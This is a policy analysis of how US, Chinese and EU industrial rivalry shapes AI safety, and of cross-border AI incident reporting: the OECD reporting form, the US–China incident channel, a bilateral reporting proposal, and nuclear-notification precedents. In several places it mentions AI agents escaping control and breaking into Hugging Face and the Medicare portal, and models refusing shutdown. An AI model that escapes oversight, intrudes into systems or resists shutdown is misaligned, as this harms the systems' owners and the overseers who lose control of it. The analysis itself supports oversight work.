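Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang made another argument at Davos in January 2025. He compared AI to a car on a fast road, whose driver can't press the accelerator with confidence without control of the brakes, according to Cao (2025), in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Putting AI into most of the economy within a few years will cause some failures.
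2. If those failures go unchecked, the public and officials will lose trust and adoption will stall.
3. Early warning and emergency response can keep the failures small.
4. So a country that builds these systems can adopt AI faster.

This gives a government that wants growth a good reason to fund AI safety, but no reason to make chips at home, since a country that imported all its AI would need safety measures just as much.

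The weak point of this argument is that safeguards have to be in place before adoption speeds up. China has set a date for reaching 70% adoption, but in September 2026 Chen's supervision platform was still a proposal and the mandatory standard for agents was still a draft. People who wrongly believe that safeguards exist may adopt AI faster than they would if they knew there were none.

Someone must also be willing to use the brakes. In September Yicai, a Chinese business daily, compared the fear of losing control of AI to early fears about steam engines and cars, and argued against stopping because of it. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes a similar position in official policy. Rejecting a general slowdown is consistent with Ding's argument, because brakes are for particular dangers. But it would be a bad sign if officials were equally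 reluctant to stop a single faulty service used by millions of people.

### Foreign models as a source of danger

Chen supplied most of the third argument, in which the danger comes from abroad:

1. Foreign models can help attackers break into Chinese systems, and foreign AI services can collect Chinese data.
2. Chinese authorities can't inspect those models or give orders to their developers.
3. With capable models of its own, China could defend its networks and keep sensitive data at home.

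China's spy chief named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a risk to Chinese infrastructure. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) calls the piece he wrote a rare official article. In the Chinese text quoted by HK01, he wrote that such models marked a new stage in which finding software flaws becomes an industry, attack and defence run automatically, and AI fights AI. He also blamed large data leaks on Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products.

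The argument works well for data leaks. A civil servant who uses a Chinese chatbot instead of an American one sends less data to the United States, though the Chinese provider could still leak that data.

Self-reliance protects only partly against cyberattacks. Even if China banned every foreign model, an agent in California could still enter a Chinese website, just as one entered Australia's Medicare portal. Finding the flaws in such sites first would help. At the legislative meetings in March 2026, the founder of the security company 360, the chairman of its rival Qi-Anxin and a delegate from China Telecom all called for using AI in cyber defence. The security companies would profit from this, but the advice is reasonable, and a country that can't buy the best foreign models has a greater need for its own.

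Chen was also thinking mainly of enemies. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) says he associates AI risk with political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thinks China sees AI safety in terms of confrontation, according to a New York Times report relayed by 世界新聞網. But nobody directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare at those targets. A warning system designed to detect hostile foreigners could miss incidents caused by a laboratory's carelessness, including a Chinese laboratory's.

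### The complaint about "technological hegemony"

Two weeks before Chen's article, Wang Lihong of the CAC included "technological hegemony" in her list of five AI risks. According to Global Times, she said that some countries use export controls to put up barriers in the supply chain, publish misleading test reports to discredit other countries' models, and exploit their advantage in training data to spread their own values. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, made a broader argument in the Communist Party's main journal. *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony* summarises it as a claim that American companies' dominance at every level of technology harms countries around the world.

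The complaint about export controls has a solid basis, because some supporters openly want to hold China back. According to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backs limits on chip exports and has called for measures that would slow China enough to widen the American lead.

The complaint about test reports is harder to assess, because Wang is not reported to have named one. She may have had in mind reports like one from NIST's AI centre in September 2025, which found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He was promoting American AI as well as giving a warning, so a Chinese official could fairly be suspicious.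 But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so Chinese researchers could repeat the test and point out any errors.

Export controls may well be unfair to China, but they are a trade dispute, not a way an AI system fails. Listing them with faulty models and runaway agents makes the list less useful to anyone deciding what to monitor. Xi himself objected in July 2026 to stretching the concept of national security, and Chen's list stretches it a long way, from political rumours to chip exports.

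### Who does the controlling?

"Controllable" can mean that AI doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, or that a model stays within its limits. It may also mean that the Communist Party decides what AI does. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, takes "safe, reliable, and controllable" to mean shaped by the Party's priorities for internal security and political-military integration.

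Officials have also used the word in its technical sense. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, stressed that AI must remain under people's control. TC260's Framework 3.0 includes cases of models that refused to shut down, and is about machines that disobey their operators. Johnson wrote a year before that framework appeared, and his reading now looks too narrow.

He is still right that the meanings can differ. A censor could consider a chatbot controllable because it refuses every forbidden political question, even if it also invents drug doses that endanger patients. China's clean-up campaign measured its success largely by the content it deleted and the products it removed. Those measures show how well the state controls AI services, but very little about how reliable the services are.

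### American leadership

The US government's stated aim in AI is to stay ahead. It doesn't talk about self-reliance, because its companies already lead. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force told CNBC in October 2026 that the goal was to "continue to win" and to do so responsibly, according to MeriTalk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*, which took the quotation from Bloomberg.

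American policy also links AI safety with industrial self-reliance. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, puts its instructions on AI incident response in the part about building American infrastructure. That part also calls for using American products in the computing systems behind the country's AI and keeping adversaries' equipment out of the networks that support it. Chinese planners make a similar argument about protecting supply.

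The main American argument against stricter rules is that slowing down helps China. ABC Color reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that Washington can't let China take the advantage. The argument has some force against a long, one-sided pause but much less against incident reporting, since a company can send a short notice about an escaped agent without stopping its research.

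Amodei, by contrast, wants a larger lead partly so that American companies can be careful without falling behind. This makes export controls a safety measure, but only if companies or the government actually use the lead to be more cautious. Kupor's remarks are not encouraging, because he said that the United States was already winning and still argued against slowing down.

Export controls give China another reason to build its own chips, and once it has them, the United States loses a way to influence how China uses AI. But removing the controls probably wouldn't end China's push for self-reliance. The Chinese government has had ambitions in high technology for decades, according to DigiChina, and Arcesati reports that self-reliance remained the top goal even after the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to vetted Chinese customers.

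### European sovereignty and simpler rules

The EU has few frontier developers and depends heavily on American chips, cloud services and models. Its leaders call their response to this dependence technological sovereignty, and Henna Virkkunen, who oversees the AI Act, has "Tech Sovereignty" in her title. In 2025 the Commission promised €20 billion for large computing centres to train AI models.

The European Union also made a version of Ding's argument. One stated purpose of the AI Act is to encourage the use of trustworthy AI, on the theory that people will adopt systems they have reason to trust. By late 2025 the Commission was putting more weight on the cost of rules. It presented the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the duties on high-risk systems, as a simplification that would help European companies compete.

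The delay also had a practical reason, since the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Enforcing vague duties without them might have created a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. But the Omnibus also postponed the reporting duties, and a hospital doesn't need a technical standard to report that a diagnostic system has injured someone.

The duties the EU postponed would have fallen on thousands of European companies, while the duties it left in force for general-purpose models fall mainly on American ones. This may be a coincidence, since the standards problem mostly affected high-risk systems. Either way, the EU can be strict about frontier models without hurting many of its own companies, which neither China nor the United States can do.

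| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial aim | Self-reliance in chips, software and models | Staying ahead of China | Less dependence on foreign technology |
| Safety as a condition of strength | Brakes allow faster adoption; secure supply | Protecting models and infrastructure from adversaries | Trustworthy AI wins more users |
| Safety as a cost | Exemptions for systems not open to the public; no general slowdown | Voluntary accord; no general slowdown | Duties on high-risk systems postponed |

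Sam Daws of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees EU, US and Chinese legislation on testing, safe deployment and monitoring as very similar, in remarks carried by the World Internet Conference (2026). The general principles are similar, but in practice all three governments treat safety as necessary to national strength when they fear an outsider, and more often as a burden when a rule would slow their own companies. The White House, for example, held back GPT-5.6 because of what hackers might do with it, but left OpenAI to police its own agents.

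### What rivalry does to incident systems

Industrial rivalry could damage incident reporting in several ways. The evidence for each is uneven.

| Possible effect | Documented | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | China publishes no count of incident reports; the White House keeps its cyber tests and thresholds secret | That rivalry is the reason, since California and the EU also keep reports confidential |
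| Distrust of foreign findings | A CAC official called some foreign test reports misleading | That Chinese authorities have ignored an accurate warning |
| States holding on to software flaws | Under its 2021 rule, China collects flaws and restricts sharing them abroad; US agencies also keep some flaws secret | That either state has exploited a flaw in an AI system reported to it |
| National champions judging themselves | China's policy on agents and the White House Accord both leave most monitoring to developers | That officials go easier on companies they fund or depend on |

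Distrust can be selective. Wang complained about misleading tests, but at the same press conference she cited the recent break-ins by frontier models as proof that AI can get out of control. Those accounts came largely from American companies and their investigators, and she had good reason to believe them, because companies rarely invent stories that embarrass them. Chinese officials may find it harder to accept a British report about Kimi K3, although that is the report Chinese companies most need to read.

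The conflict of interest over national champions is probably the most serious of these problems. Suppose a ministry has subsidised a chipmaker, pushed data centres to buy its chips and praised the result as a national achievement. If a fault in those chips then causes an AI service to fail, the ministry can't report the cause without admitting that its own policy contributed. American officials face a similar temptation to play down failures by companies they count on to beat China. Kupor has at least promised that the government won't "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves, and his task force is considering how to verify their claims.

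### How self-reliance could help oversight

The opposing argument is that governments can supervise domestic companies far more easily than foreign ones. If the agent in the Medicare portal had belonged to an Australian laboratory, the police could have seized its logs and a court could have ordered it to stop. China can send officials to a laboratory in Hangzhou but not to one in San Francisco. Domestic chips and software are also easier to inspect, because regulators can demand the designs.

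Chapter 12 of the five-year plan promises stronger nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power. The purpose is to match supply with demand, but officials who can see where large amounts of computing power are going could also notice an unusual training run or find the servers behind a runaway agent. Nobody is known to have used the monitoring this way, so its benefit for oversight is hypothetical, as is the harm to safety budgets.

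Experience elsewhere suggests that a domestic AI industry is not enough for a government to act on AI risks, and not always necessary. The United States is home to most of the leading laboratories, but no federal agency clearly has the power to stop a dangerous test. Italy had no control over DeepSeek's development, yet it quickly ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Having a company in their own country helps regulators most with training and testing, which foreign regulators cannot control.

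China's industrial strategy also reduces this advantage. The State Council promotes open-source AI, partly to make Chinese models popular around the world. Open weights make outside scrutiny easier, since researchers anywhere can test the model. But once a Chinese company has published a model, neither the Chinese nor the US government can recall it.

Subsidies could connect industry and safety in practice as well as in wording. The state could require any laboratory that receives its cheap computing power to keep its agents' logs, let an independent body read them and report any escape within a day. Chapter 12 of the five-year plan sets no such condition. The requirement would cost little compared with 500 billion yuan, and it would cover the unreleased models that China's present rules mostly miss.

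## Sharing incident information between countries

A government may learn nothing about an AI agent run by a foreign company, even if its own companies report incidents promptly. Suppose a laboratory in California tests an agent on rented servers in Finland, and the agent breaks into a hospital's booking system in Kenya. The laboratory has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it reports the break-in to the AI Office in Brussels. The people who could help the hospital are in the United States, Finland and Kenya, but the only officials who know about the break-in are in Brussels and have no particular reason to contact Kenya.

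No general rule appears to require the first government that hears of an AI incident to tell the others. The EU's AI Act allows, but doesn't require, the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. The officials who may receive a developer's report under California's SB 53 are all American. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes closest to such a rule. Its parties promise to exchange relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law "as appropriate", so each party can decide when to share.

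In 2026, most known warnings to foreign victims came from companies, as with the Medicare breach. A company can warn the organisations whose systems its agent entered, but it may not know who else runs the same vulnerable software. A national cybersecurity agency that has been told about the incident is more likely to know.

### The OECD's common form

The OECD has worked on making reports from different countries comparable. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 fields for an incident report, seven of them mandatory. They began with 88 candidate fields from four existing resources, including a private database of AI incidents and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four resources, then added 19 to fill gaps.

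| Subject | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | Title; description; how the AI system is related to it; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; its developer or deployer |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system wrongly |
| People | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; which OECD principles are at stake |
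| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; how widely the system is deployed |
| Data, model and task | None | Links to the training data, the model or several systems interacting; usage rights; task; degree of autonomy |
| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

The severity field runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so people can also use the form for events that have done no harm yet.

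Some of the information a foreign government would need first is optional on the form. A valid report could leave out the country, the date and the developer's name, so the official who received it might not know whom to call. Requiring only a few fields makes sense for a form open to anyone, since a bystander may not know which model was involved. Perset and colleagues note that other reporting systems may want to make more fields mandatory. An authority that wanted to use the form for urgent alerts would also have to add new fields, because none of the existing 29 covers when someone discovered the incident or which other governments already know about it.

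The framework sets a format for data but doesn't require anyone to submit any. If governments adopt it, companies could still save work by sending much the same report to several of them. The European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted its reporting rules for high-risk systems to align with the OECD's work. The G7 also has a reporting process for AI developers, but companies use it to describe how they follow a voluntary code of conduct, not to report individual incidents.

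### A monitor built from news reports

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds incidents and hazards in the news. In March 2025 it drew on outlets that the OECD considered reputable, based on a ranking of websites by traffic. Each entry records details such as the type of harm, its severity, the country and the industry. Officials can use the monitor to look for foreign cases that resemble a problem at home, or to see what kinds of harm the press is reporting.

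The monitor can't show how often AI systems fail. If the number of entries doubles, AI systems may be failing more often, more people may be using them, or editors may have become more interested. Ranking by traffic probably also favours large outlets over a local newspaper covering a welfare office's faulty model.

A news-based monitor also cannot give early warning of failures inside a laboratory. The Medicare breach could not have appeared in it until the Australian government announced it, 14 weeks after it happened. The OECD planned to accept reports from the public as well, which would help with harms that victims can see, but a company that wants to keep an incident quiet won't report it.

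The OECD's recall portal, which holds recalls issued by government authorities in 47 jurisdictions, could be a model for official cooperation on AI incidents. Recalls are easy to share because they are already public, whereas California and the EU keep AI incident reports largely confidential and China publishes none. Governments could still share versions of these reports without the companies' names, like California's planned annual summaries.

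### The US–China channel

The United States and China announced a direct channel for AI incidents after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly the same.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
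| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither text defines an incident or sets a time limit for a warning, and these omissions matter more than the disagreement over the name.

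The US-China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. China's commerce ministry said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead it and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This puts the dialogue in the hands of two senior officials who meet often, but disputes over tariffs could disrupt it, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

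Trump lowered expectations as soon as the summit ended, saying of America's lead in AI, "I'm not looking to open it up" (Jamaica Gleaner, *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, 2026). A short warning about an escaped AI agent wouldn't give away much of that lead, though a detailed one might.

According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in a speech reported on 11 November that the two countries were still setting up the channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reports that he planned to raise the subject at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the following week.

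Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in any military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

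The two presidents discussed AI in November, and Bessent spoke to Chinese officials on the same trip. Those talks could count as the exchange promised for that month, but no separate session of the dialogue appears to have become public by early December, and neither government had said that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

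### When to send a warning

The best argument for the channel is that an accident can look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche imagined, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as writing that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered the intrusion.

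Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

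Triolo's trigger fits LaRoche's argument better, because an intrusion can alarm a government before it does any damage. But that trigger would also produce far more messages. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and officials would soon stop treating so many notices as urgent. The two governments could limit the channel to intrusions into government systems and critical infrastructure, plus any incident that causes the kind of harm Chan describes.

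Triolo also thinks that both countries would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents at home. This is largely right for warnings. The US government can't warn China about an escaped agent if the laboratory hasn't reported it, and no federal law requires the laboratory to do so. But governments could also use the channel to ask questions. If a Chinese power company found an intruder on servers that an American laboratory rents, Chinese officials could ask whether the intruder was an agent being tested, and American officials could call the laboratory. Such questions might be more useful than warnings at first, given how many laboratories failed to notice their own agents in 2026.

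### A proposal for reporting between the two countries

A short, undated paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, fills in some of what the governments left open. Its main premise is the same as LaRoche's, that one side may mistake a small failure for a hostile act and escalate. Each government would report an AI incident to the other within 48 hours if it caused any of the following:

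- the death of, or serious harm to, more than one person
- economic losses of more than $200,000
- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or its disruption for over an hour.

The report would describe the model, the failure, the harm, whether anyone had contained the problem, and what would happen next. It would go through existing secure contacts, and the two countries' AI safety institutes would coordinate the exchange. Because the governments mistrust each other, the paper recommends making reports voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

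These triggers don't fit the paper's premise very well. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and cost little money, so it might not have qualified, although it is the kind of event that a rival could misread. The paper is about deployed AI systems, but most of the 2026 incidents happened in training or testing. The 48 hours also run from the incident itself, and OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the Medicare breach, so such a deadline would have passed before anyone could meet it.

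The financial threshold has the opposite problem. Under China's cybersecurity measures, a financial loss doesn't by itself require an operator to report an incident unless it reaches 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. China would therefore have promised to tell the United States about some losses that Chinese companies don't have to report to their own government.

### Can a rival believe the report?

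Suppose an American laboratory's AI agent enters a Chinese power company's network, and the US government tells China's that this was an accident during a test. A government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same thing. The paper proposes that a group of developers from both countries review incident reports, but it doesn't explain how the group could verify them.

The power company could check some of the laboratory's claims. The laboratory could list every machine that the agent accessed, and the company could compare the list with its own logs. The laboratory could also announce when it would end the run, and the company could check whether the intrusion stopped then. Neither step would prove that the intrusion was an accident, but a complete list would be some evidence of one, because a spy agency would be reluctant to reveal everything it had reached.

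That evidence could also expose secrets. A list of machines, with the agent's route between them, would help Chinese engineers work out what an unreleased American model can do. The joint review therefore seems unrealistic. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 excerpts from its agents' reasoning, and the company seems unlikely to show more to its Chinese competitors.

The recipient could misuse a report as well. If China warned the United States that an agent had got through a common type of firewall, American intelligence officers would learn of a way through it. Either government could also publish an embarrassing report to discredit the other's products. A first message would be safer if it gave only the target, the time and whether the agent had stopped.

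Voluntary reporting makes sharing incident information more acceptable to both governments, but it also means that neither can treat the other's silence as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### Lessons from nuclear accidents

Governments have already solved part of this problem for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later. The United States and China have both joined.

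The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger people there. The state responsible must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It gives the accident's nature, time and exact location, and then sends what the others need to limit the harm, such as the likely cause, the weather and its own measurements. Each state also keeps a contact point available around the clock. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

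Two features of the convention would suit AI. The duty to notify starts when a release is likely, even if no harm has occurred yet, and the affected countries must be told directly. The US–China channel so far looks more like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which lets leaders talk but doesn't oblige them to share anything. LaRoche also cites that hotline, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

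The comparison with nuclear accidents fails in several ways. A government knows where its reactors are and licenses the people who run them, but it may not know that a laboratory is testing an AI agent. Meteorologists can forecast which countries lie in the path of a radioactive cloud, while an agent can enter a network anywhere. An AI incident is also more likely than a radioactive leak to look like an attack on a neighbour, and a report on an AI model would reveal more about a country's technical lead.

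Nuclear accidents and AI incidents differ most in how easily other countries can detect them. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source and sent no notification, but its neighbours could assess the danger from their own measurements. The victim of an AI agent can measure the damage to its own systems, but it may see only a rented server and have no way to tell who was running the agent.

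The United States and China could set up permanent contact points like the convention's without resolving any of these difficulties. By early December, neither country had publicly named an office to serve as one.
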